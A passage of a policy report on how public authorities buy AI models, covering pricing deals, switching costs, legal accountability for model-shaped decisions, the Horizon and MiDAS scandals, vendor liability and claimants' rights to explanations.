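| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Same price, extended twice, now to 28 February 2027 |
| USAi, GSA's own platform | Free | A platform fee plus the cost of use |

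Neither the ChatGPT terms (GSA, 2026) nor the Claude terms (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*) require a minimum purchase. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports the second Gemini extension, and FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* reports the end of free access to GSA's own platform.

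Prices rose for two of the three commercial products, as a GSA official had said they "eventually" would. But agencies kept large discounts, a better outcome than Tillipman's warning suggested. New customers get these discounts too, which limits how far a vendor can exploit the agencies that already depend on it. GSA also negotiated for the whole government while three vendors competed for its business. A single benefits office would have much less bargaining power, though FedScoop reports that some agencies used the OneGov offers to negotiate their own contracts.

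It is too early to know what agencies will pay. GSA values the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion for roughly 3.5 million employees, or $400 each. This rough guide to the discounts' value probably overstates the real saving, since agencies would have bought fewer licences at full price. OpenAI has also waived a licence fee of $15 a month per user (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). If OpenAI brought the fee back, an agency with 10,000 users would pay $1.8 million a year.

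Paying by use makes budgets harder to plan. Wilkinson cites the analyst firm Gartner, which blames vendors for not clearly explaining how they count and bill tokens, and a Forrester analyst, who warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. The benefits office has a steadier workload, but its bill could still rise at the same price per token if a new model writes more text for each claim.

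Technology companies have made free offers to the American government before. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026), a ProPublica article, describes how the Biden administration asked technology companies for help after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and a "free" security upgrade. Dudley's lesson is that such offers are not really free. A security upgrade is unusually hard to give up, because an agency that later refuses to pay has to find a replacement or weaken its defences. AI assistants are easier to give up, but both offers put a product into daily use before the agency has to budget for it.

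### Cloud bundles

Many authorities buy AI from the company that already hosts their data and office software. Farrell and Klemperer call the trouble of buying different products from different sellers "shopping costs", which encourage sellers to offer a full range. Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts* describes how Microsoft's OneGov package combined discounts on office software, cloud services and security tools with up to 12 free months of Copilot for some customers. An agency that wanted to drop only Copilot would have to consider what would happen to its other discounts, though Quartz goes too far in expecting paid renewal to become unavoidable once staff rely on Copilot every day.

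Authorities also get AI in products they bought for another reason. GSA acquired software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. An agency that gets AI this way never compares it with other vendors' AI.

After examining the cloud market for three years, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that customers rarely switch providers and that Amazon and Microsoft have "significant unilateral market power". According to The Next Web, British public bodies spent £17.7 billion with major technology suppliers, of which £9.9 billion (55%) went to the largest cloud companies or their resellers.

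The CMA nevertheless accepted voluntary commitments instead of imposing binding rules. The commitments cover egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out, and interoperability, meaning how well one company's services work with another's. The CMA opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's software licensing. Cloud companies argue that customers stay because large providers are cheaper and more secure, which is surely part of the explanation. Lower egress fees would make it cheaper to move the benefits office's records, but the office would still have to pay to rewrite the software that uses them.

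Changing only the model is easier, because the large cloud companies sell models from several developers. But the rest of the service would stay with the same cloud company, as with GOV.UK Chat.

### What agencies could and couldn't switch quickly

Language models are easier to replace than most older software. They take in and return text, have similar interfaces, and use instructions written in ordinary language. After President Trump's order in February 2026, the State Department replaced the model in its chatbot within days, though the new model's training data ended 13 months earlier (Defense One, 2026).

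The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also began moving Elsa, its staff assistant, from Claude to Gemini. According to AlvaMed's *FDA AI Review Tools*, a consultancy's guide, the agency's reviewers had to adapt their prompts and recheck outputs while it was about 20% understaffed. An FDA employee quoted in NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* said that losing Claude would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". This early reaction may have been too pessimistic, but it fits the general pattern that connecting another model took much less time than regaining confidence in the work.

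In October, with the $1 offer about to end, the health department, which includes the FDA, announced that it would give Anthropic a temporary contract without competition. It said that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarising (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). Tillipman told Alder that other products could probably do such general work and that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. The department had already lost access to Claude once that year and had reason to avoid another gap, and it planned a later competition with several winners. Still, its decision to skip competition suggests that staff habits and existing set-ups can keep an agency with a vendor even when rival models are easy to connect.

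The benefits office can use the same reasoning to work out how far its switching cost would fall. Suppose a common interface reduces the cost of connecting the rival's tool from £500,000 to £50,000, and an existing approval reduces the cost of the security work from £300,000 to £50,000. The other £700,000 remains, because officials still have to learn the tool and the office still has to redo its prompts, tests and fine-tuning. The switching cost is now £800,000, so the present supplier can charge up to £1.8 million a year instead of £2.15 million. If the office had relied on prompts instead of fine-tuning a model, the limit would be £1.7 million.

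The office may not benefit from easier switching between models. It pays the integrator, which could move the tool to a cheaper model and keep the saving. Unless the contract lets the office share such savings or take its prompts and data elsewhere, easier switching may simply increase the integrator's profit, while officials have to get used to another model.

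## Who answers for a decision that a vendor's model shaped?

The public authority answers for the decision. If the invented benefits office wrongly refuses a claim because its tool recommended refusal, the claimant appeals against the office. The office can't defend the refusal by blaming the vendor's model, because buying a tool does not transfer the power to decide. In practice this helps claimants less than it seems to, because the officials who have to answer for the refusal may know little about how the tool works, and the companies that know more are not usually parties to the case.

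### Discretion that an authority cannot hand over

English law has two rules on who may exercise a public power, and other common-law countries have similar ones. The rule against unlawful delegation stops a body from passing on a power that Parliament gave it, unless the law allows it to. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a board had handed its power to discipline dockers to the port manager, and the Court of Appeal held that his suspensions had no legal effect. The second rule lets civil servants decide in a minister's name because the law treats their acts as the minister's, but it does not cover an integrator or a model vendor.

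The rule against fettering applies to a body that keeps its power but stops using its judgement. An authority may follow a policy as long as it is willing to consider exceptions. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to dig for minerals on good farmland if the agriculture minister objected. The High Court overturned a refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An official who signs whatever a model recommends is in much the same position as the housing minister.

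Neither rule forbids taking advice. American law makes a similar distinction. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let the federal communications regulator rely on a private company's financial projections because the regulator kept the final decision.

A court would need evidence that officials had stopped deciding, and a low overrule rate could be part of it. Suppose the office's tool is right on 95% of its 40,000 monthly claims, so it makes 2,000 wrong recommendations a month. If officials overrule it 100 times a month and are right every time, they still approve 1,900 wrong recommendations, which suggests that their review is mostly a formality. But a low overrule rate is weak evidence without an estimate of the tool's accuracy, because officials would also rarely need to overrule a nearly perfect tool.

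Officials don't always follow a model's recommendations. Moon and colleagues review studies in which child-welfare caseworkers overrode recommendations they thought were wrong, or changed what they entered to get a different result. Changing the inputs may protect a family, but it also leaves a false record of why the agency acted.

Legislatures can let computers make official decisions. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if one of the minister's officers is responsible for its operation. Parliament passed that law when benefit computers applied rules that programmers had written. It is unclear in what sense an officer is responsible for the operation of a closed model that a foreign company runs and can alter or withdraw. Germany's general law on administrative procedure is stricter, allowing fully automated decisions only where another law permits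 them and an official would have had no discretion.

### A letter that was not a decision

Sometimes it is unclear whether an authority has decided anything. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer owed the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) A$1,156,788, about A$335,000 of it interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. An ATO officer discussed the request with him and his accountant, then typed some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the letter before it went out. The ATO agreed in the letter to accept A$839,115 by 30 January 2015, supposedly including interest. Relying on the letter, Mr Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The ATO later called the letter a mistake and cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

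About A$318,000 depended on whether the ATO had already used its power to cancel the interest, because if it had, it could not decide again. The trial judge found that the letter did not purport to record a decision, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) recounts. All three appeal judges disagreed and read the letter much as Mr Pintarich did, but two of them still ruled against him. In their view, a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. They found that no decision had been made because the officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest.

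Justice Duncan Kerr, dissenting, thought the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. Without such a test, an authority could disown its letters by giving evidence about what its staff had been thinking. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted they would be rare, given how much officials and automated systems now depend on each other.

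Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty* (Campbell, 2018). A later journal article, *‘It is a bad look’*, takes its title from a senior ATO officer's description of the agency's refusal to cancel the interest.

Kerr's concern applies more strongly to language models than to templates, because a model can write a different letter for every claimant. If a benefits official signed an award without reading it, the office might use the majority's reasoning to withdraw the award after the claimant had spent the money. A claimant could use the same reasoning to argue that a refusal nobody had considered was not a decision and that the claim was still open. The ruling concerned one Australian tax power and does not bind courts in other countries. A legislature can also settle the question in advance.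 Australian law on business names, for example, treats a computer's decision as the agency's own.

### How responsibility thins out along the chain

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) treat accountability as a relationship in which someone explains their actions to a body, such as a court or regulator, that can impose consequences. This works only if the right people have to explain themselves. In a supply chain, each organisation usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps one step further. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the point beyond which an organisation cannot see the "accountability horizon".

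If the benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, the official, the integrator and the vendor could each explain the error truthfully without accepting responsibility for it. The official has 15 minutes for each claim and relies on a summary from a tool her employer told her to use. The integrator wrote the prompt. The vendor trained the model but may not know that anyone uses it for benefit claims, and its terms leave customers to check the outputs.

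The same problem weakens risk assessment, which requires knowing how a model was made and how people use it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no organisation knows enough about both. Vendors' service terms also disclaim liability for what customers do with the service. The paper predates the final text of the EU's AI Act, which now requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. This helps the integrator more than the authority, which is one step further from the maker.

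A contract does not necessarily settle who is responsible. In data protection cases, the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly looked at who actually controls the processing, rather than at how a contract labels the parties. Someone still has to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate. According to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, most proposed rules assume that one organisation has the power to control the system, but in AI supply chains often none does.

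Buying a system can also leave no one answerable for the policy choices in it. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that designing a machine-learning system involves such choices, including which kind of error is worse. An American agency that makes policy must normally give reasons and often has to hear from the public. When it buys a system, procurement law applies instead, and generally only competing vendors can challenge the contract. Experts cited in *Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (2024) say such purchases are probably even more common in state and local government than in federal agencies.

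Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, commercial software that Wisconsin used in sentencing to predict reoffending. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence partly because the software took gender into account. When the case reached the US Supreme Court in 2017, the federal government's lawyer accepted that this use of gender raised a serious constitutional question, but argued against hearing the case because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. The Court declined to hear it. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had ever considered the question and concluded that the state had left the choice to the vendor.

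Wisconsin was not unusual. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent records requests to 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction supplied its algorithm along with details of how it was developed.

One advantage of a language model over COMPAS is that an authority can write its policy into the prompt in ordinary words. The benefits office could instruct the tool to ask for more evidence when a medical report is out of date, and publish that instruction. But no prompt covers everything. When the evidence is thin, the model will lean towards award or refusal in ways nobody at the office chose, and the office will learn which way only by testing.

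### Horizon: the state paid first

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in the software made branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office made subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, pay for them. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters itself. The courts convicted hundreds of people of theft, fraud or false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who faced a £36,000 shortfall at her Hampshire branch in 2006, was among those wrongly prosecuted, according to the BBC. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes imprisonment, bankruptcy, homelessness and suicides.

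The design made the accusations hard to answer because subpostmasters could see their own branch's figures but not the central data behind them. Some Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. More than 500 subpostmasters had to sue as a group before the High Court found, in 2019, that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls.

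By 31 July 2026 the redress schemes had paid about £1.666 billion to over 13,300 claimants, according to the government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). That averages about £125,000 each. Lloyd (2026) reported in *Post Office scandal* that by late October the total had passed £1.7 billion and 87% of claims had been settled. Taxpayers fund the redress because the government is the Post Office's only shareholder.

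The Business and Trade Committee's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2026) puts the cost of the scandal at £2 billion and reports that Fujitsu had contributed nothing by March 2026. Fujitsu has acknowledged a "moral obligation" to contribute. It says that it is discussing a contribution with the government and that it has voluntarily restricted its bids for new public contracts (Newswav, *Anger as Fujitsu ‘yet to contribute a penny’*). It still supplies the Post Office and several government departments.

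There is a reasonable argument for waiting until the public inquiry has reported on fault before setting Fujitsu's share of the cost. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists the inquiry's subjects, which include what senior people at both the Post Office and Fujitsu knew. In *Letter from the Minister for Small Business and Economic Transformation*, McDougall (2026) told the committee that the government wanted a substantial contribution from Fujitsu and that the amount depended on the inquiry's second report. As a result, the state has carried the cost for years while Fujitsu's liability is still open to negotiation.

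The Post Office also still depends on Fujitsu. In June 2026 it had yet to sign part of the contract for Horizon's replacement, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026). But such a scandal can happen without an outside supplier. The government is now investigating Capture, an earlier accounting program that the Post Office developed itself.

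### Michigan: fraud findings without an official

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on a system called MiDAS in October 2013. FAST Enterprises built it, SAS Institute supplied fraud-detection software and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system could decide by itself that the claimant had committed fraud. Many people had stopped claiming by then and no longer checked their accounts. MiDAS also sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly across all of its weeks, so someone who worked for one month and claimed benefits for the next two appeared to have earned money while claiming.

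The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, so a person with $5,000 in dispute would owe $25,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The state later reviewed its findings from 2013 to 2015. About 85% of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made alone were wrong, as were about 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some part, for a total of about 44,000 wrong findings. The error rate was roughly half as high when staff were involved, although they may have handled a different mix of cases, and a 44% error rate is still indefensible.

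The agency stopped the fully automated findings in 2015 and refunded money it had wrongly taken. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state settled for $20 million. That is about $450 for each wrong finding, although the settlement did not cover everyone with a wrong finding.

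Claimants also sued the three companies in federal court. The companies argued that, as private businesses, they were not bound by the Constitution. In 2018 the trial judge let the constitutional claims continue because the claimants had plausibly alleged that the companies worked closely with the state on the system. But no reported ruling ordered any of the three to compensate the claimants, so Michigan bore the costs that courts and settlements imposed.

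### What carries over to language models

In both scandals, people had to disprove a computer's output without access to the system, and no single case revealed the pattern. It took hundreds of subpostmasters with shortfalls to point to a fault, because one alone looked careless or dishonest. Claimants at the benefits office would have the same difficulty if a new model made the tool slightly stricter.

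Fujitsu ran Horizon for one customer, the Post Office, and knew what it was for, and its staff gave evidence for the prosecution. A vendor that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of customers knows much less about each use, so it is harder to blame for a particular decision. The kind of blame directed at Fujitsu fits the integrator better than the model vendor.

Experts could trace Horizon's and MiDAS's faults to specific bugs and design choices. A language model's errors may have no identifiable cause, but an authority can count them by testing the model on past claims. Courts may therefore have to accept statistical evidence about a group of cases instead of proof of a particular bug. The presumption that a computer works properly makes little sense for a model that can give different answers to the same question. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming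 the presumption.

An error may also be harder to notice in a fluent explanation than in a bare number. Some of Michigan's claimants knew at once that the accusation was absurd. A well-written refusal letter with a plausible but wrong reason might persuade both the official and the claimant, though this is a guess.

### Treating the vendor as part of the state

In American constitutional law, a private party can count as a "state actor" if it works closely enough with the state on a state function. The Supreme Court held in *West v. Atkins* (1988) that a doctor under contract to treat prisoners was a state actor. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz argue in *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019) that courts should apply this idea to vendors whose AI shapes government decisions. Otherwise, an agency can claim not to understand the system while its vendor denies any constitutional duty.

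The argument fits companies like Michigan's suppliers, which built a system for one public task, and it fits an integrator nearly as well. It is much weaker against the vendor of a general-purpose model, since a company doesn't become part of the state just because the state buys its product. The argument would also miss important federal agencies. The statute people use for these claims covers action under state law, and in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) the Supreme Court refused to allow a comparable damages claim against a company running a federal facility. A taxpayer harmed by a tool at the IRS would probably get nothing this way.

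Britain's Human Rights Act covers private bodies that perform public functions, but the courts have read this narrowly. In *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), the House of Lords decided that a private care home was not performing a public function when it housed residents at a council's expense. Parliament reversed the result for care homes. A software company would be harder to bring under the Act because it never deals with the claimant.

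Agency law may offer a more promising argument for holding vendors liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that a vendor's screening software discriminated against him. Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that the vendor could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated part of hiring to it. In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants too. These were preliminary rulings about employers, not public bodies. Applied to public bodies, the same reasoning would fit a tool that recommends refusals better than one that drafts letters, because it depends on whether the customer delegated a decision.

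### Liability without a cap

Commercial contracts commonly cap a supplier's liability at about a year's fees. Suppose the benefits office pays its integrator £1.4 million a year, and for a year the tool wrongly recommends refusing one more claim in every hundred. If officials accept every recommendation, 4,800 people are wrongly refused. Besides paying the benefits it already owed them, the office spends £500 per person on staff time and compensation, or £2.4 million in total.

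- cost of putting it right: 4,800 × £500 = £2.4 million
- most the office can recover: £1.4 million
- left with the office: £1 million

Without a cap, the integrator would owe the full £2.4 million, so it would have a stronger reason to test the tool. It would then try to recover the money from the model vendor, whose own terms probably cap its liability.

Suppliers have a serious objection, which is that they can't price a risk with no upper limit. If each person's loss were as large as the average Horizon payment of £125,000, the same 4,800 errors would cost £600 million. An integrator with a £1.4 million contract would go bankrupt long before it had paid that. Small firms might stop bidding, which would leave the work to the few companies large enough to carry the risk. An authority that could recover everything might also check less carefully. A high cap on liability, backed by compulsory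 insurance, would probably secure more money than unlimited liability for a company that can't pay.

A liability clause protects the authority, which has to sue to use it, and gives the claimant nothing directly. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will let some people claim from the producer. It covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Producers are liable for defects without proof of fault and cannot exclude that liability by contract. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who has lost only a benefit payment cannot claim under it. The European Commission announced in early 2025 that it was withdrawing a separate proposal on liability for AI.

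### A named official

A law could require each authority to name one official who answers for each tool. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses "responsibility scrutability" to mean that outsiders can identify who is responsible for a government action. He thinks the US Supreme Court has been pursuing this aim by other means. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), it ended the protection that had kept presidents from freely dismissing the heads of independent agencies, which makes the President more clearly responsible for what those agencies do. But the ruling doesn't help a claimant find out who approved a summarising tool.

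The main objection is that a named official can become a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A caseworker who signs 20 claims a day would be in that position, so the named official should be someone senior enough to switch the tool off and pay for testing. Not every authority has such a person. Tech Policy Press' *Want accountable AI in government* raises the question of who in a local government has both the capacity and the leverage to manage the risks of AI it has bought, particularly when the purchase bypassed the usual tender.

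Individuals also tend to be held responsible late. On 30 November 2026, police said the investigation into the Horizon scandal was focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* page. That was nearly seven years after the High Court found the faults. Having a name on a register would at least let claimants and courts ask questions while the tool was still in use.

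Caputo proposes records that such an official could use to account for a decision. An agency would keep a dossier on each model's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A model update that changed the rule the agency in effect applies would require a new public process. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their tools properly. Audits cost less per decision than reviewing every case, but a tool can pass an audit with 95% accuracy and still be wrong about the person who is appealing, so a court should defer on the tool's general quality but not on the individual result. The official would also need a real choice when the model changes. If the vendor gives 60 days' notice and the office has no fallback, the official can only approve the successor or stop the service, and will answer for the vendor's change either way.

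## Can a person get an explanation when the model is a trade secret?

An authority can usually explain why it refused a claim without revealing anything about the vendor's model, since the decision and the reasons are the authority's own. Finding out how much the model influenced the result is harder, and hardly anyone outside the vendor will get to see the weights of a closed model.

Suppose the benefits office refuses a disability claim after its AI tool recommended refusal. The claimant may want the reasons for the decision, for example that the medical evidence doesn't show she is unable to walk 50 metres. She may want the logic of the system, meaning how the tool used her data to reach its recommendation. Or she may want the tool's code or weights, so that an expert can examine them. Different laws cover each request, and an authority that meets one has not necessarily met its duty to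 provide another.

The duty to give reasons comes mainly from national administrative law and is much older than AI. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes require them in particular cases. Universal Credit claimants, for example, can ask for a written statement of reasons within a month if the decision notice didn't include one. In *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), a planning case, the House of Lords held that reasons must be intelligible and show how the authority resolved the main disputed issues. German law requires written decisions to give the essential facts and legal grounds. An authority can omit these when it makes the decision with automatic equipment and the case doesn't call for reasons, but that exception dates from the 1970s, when computers couldn't write individual reasons.

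### Two European rulings on credit scores

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions, but public authorities can make them if a law authorises them and contains suitable safeguards.

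An authority could try to avoid both articles by having an official sign every recommendation. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made that harder. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal how it weighted her data. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no one to ask, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

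The officials in the hypothetical example, who overrule their tool in 100 of 40,000 claims, surely draw strongly on it. The *SCHUFA* ruling probably extends to a public body's own tool, but this is not certain because the case concerned a private contract and a separate scoring company.

In its next major ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice set out what the explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a bad risk. The scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was good.

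An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. He also wanted the company to list the scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the information. The Court of Justice held instead that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, and the system's complexity did not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

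The court also held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access to their data when this would compromise a business secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in each case. This can lead to partial disclosure, but the company can't withhold everything.

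The duty would fall mainly on the benefits office, because it decides why and how to use claimants' data. The vendor's secrecy doesn't release the office from that duty. The office can give a judge its prompts, records and test results, but it can't hand over weights it doesn't have. A data protection authority can demand information from companies that process data on the office's behalf, though doing so with a vendor abroad could be slow.

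### Did the EU postpone Article 86?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a more specific right. Someone adversely affected by a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can ask the organisation using it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so the right still applies if an official signs it off. The listed uses include deciding eligibility for public benefits and helping courts research and interpret facts and law, but not ordinary tax assessment.

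The 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most listed uses. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national supervisors were not ready in time. But the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. The right to an explanation is in another chapter, under Article 86, and has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*.

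It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from FPF, a data policy think tank, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A claimant in December 2026 could argue that the Act already lists benefits tools as high-risk. The office could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. Both readings are plausible, but under the second, Article 86 would have almost no effect for 16 months.

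FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the date by which systems that public authorities already use must comply. Under the amending regulation, an existing system keeps this grace period only while its design stays the same, and a significant change makes the full duties apply. Replacing the model that writes the recommendations looks like a significant change, though a lawyer could argue otherwise. If it is, a vendor that retired a model in early 2028 could bring the legal deadline forward by more than two years.

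Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, argues that courts should still interpret Article 86 in light of *Dun & Bradstreet*. BEUC wants organisations to provide explanations before anyone asks, and to give prompt reasons for any refusal. In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together were still to come.

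### Britain's looser rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions on most lawful grounds. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a disability claim has more protection than one that depends only on income.

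The new rules apply to decisions without "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that ministers can define further by regulation. An official who spends 15 minutes on a file is probably meaningfully involved, but one who approves a batch of recommendations unread is not. The line between these cases is hard to place. British courts may consider *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet*, but don't have to follow them because both came after Brexit.

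Article 15 of the UK GDPR still gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. But an exemption covers information whose release would be likely to prejudice the assessment or collection of tax. HMRC used a similar ground when it first withheld information from Thomas Elsbury. The exemption sensibly protects fraud models, but an agency can easily stretch it to cover a tool that only summarises letters.

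### Spain's Supreme Court orders the release of code

None of these data protection rights gives the claimant the program itself. In Spain, Civio, a foundation that investigates public bodies, eventually obtained the right to the source code of BOSCO through freedom of information law. BOSCO is a government application that electricity companies use to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount for vulnerable households. Civio asked for the code in 2018, and Spain's transparency council granted it the technical specification and test results but not the code.

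Two courts sided with the government, largely on grounds of intellectual property and security. They relied on an official's report that attackers might use the code to reach sensitive data or mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's machines. The government also argued that BOSCO was only a tool and that anyone could still challenge the resulting decision in court. This argument is fair when an authority gives proper reasons for its decisions, but BOSCO's output included none.

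Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release BOSCO's code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). According to Civio (2025), the judges gave weight to the fact that BOSCO decided automatically instead of supporting an official, and that one error could deny the discount to thousands of people. They accepted that publishing code may carry risks but required the government to show them in the particular case. They also thought outside scrutiny could make a program safer by exposing its weaknesses.

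The ruling would help much less against a vendor. The court gave less weight to the intellectual property objection because the state owned BOSCO and did not sell it. A model's weights are among its vendor's most valuable assets, so a court weighing the same interests could easily rule against disclosure.

A model's weights would also be less useful to a claimant than BOSCO's code. At the hearing, Civio asked, as a fallback, for just the part or line of code that made the decision, so it could check whether the program contained the legal criteria. A language model has no such line, and the nearest equivalent in the benefits office is the prompt. If the office rather than its integrator owns the prompt, the Spanish court's reasoning fits it quite well.

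### Two American cases about secret scores

American courts have approached secrecy through due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) established that a welfare agency must give recipients notice with reasons and a hearing before stopping their payments. The case did not settle what happens when part of the reasoning is inside a company's product.

*State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin case, concerned the secrecy of the COMPAS risk assessment tool as well as its use of gender. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the weighting of the tool's factors as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see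 how it had produced the scores.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Loomis could check the public records and his own answers that the program used, and the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to use them to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings, including one that the company keeps its scoring method secret. Such a warning does little to help the defendant. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had not understood COMPAS well enough. The court had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

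Teachers in Houston had more success a year later. Their school district rated them partly with software from SAS Institute, one of the companies behind Michigan's MiDAS. The software estimated how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results, and the district aimed to remove most of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS kept its method secret, teachers couldn't reproduce their scores, and the district did not check them. Correcting one teacher's score was difficult because a new analysis would change everyone else's.

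In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. He let their due process claim go to trial but rejected their other constitutional claims. He did not think the teachers were entitled to SAS's trade secrets, and wrote that if the district's policy was unconstitutional, the remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the secrets protected. The parties settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

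The Houston approach suits closed models because a court can stop an authority from relying on an output that no one can check, without forcing a foreign vendor to publish anything. But the Houston decision was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, whereas *Loomis* came from a state's highest court.

The table applies these laws to a claimant whose refusal an official signed after a tool recommended it.

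| Law | Reasons for the refusal | How the tool works | Code or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Only as part of explaining an automated decision | Yes, if the official drew strongly on the tool | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Main elements of the decision | The tool's role, if the right is already usable | No |
| British law | Yes, under benefits rules | Yes, if no human was meaningfully involved | No |
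| Spanish law after BOSCO | Yes, under administrative law | Yes, under the GDPR | Possibly, if the state owns the program |
| American due process | Yes, when an agency stops a benefit | Perhaps enough to check the result | No |

### Do language models explain themselves accurately?

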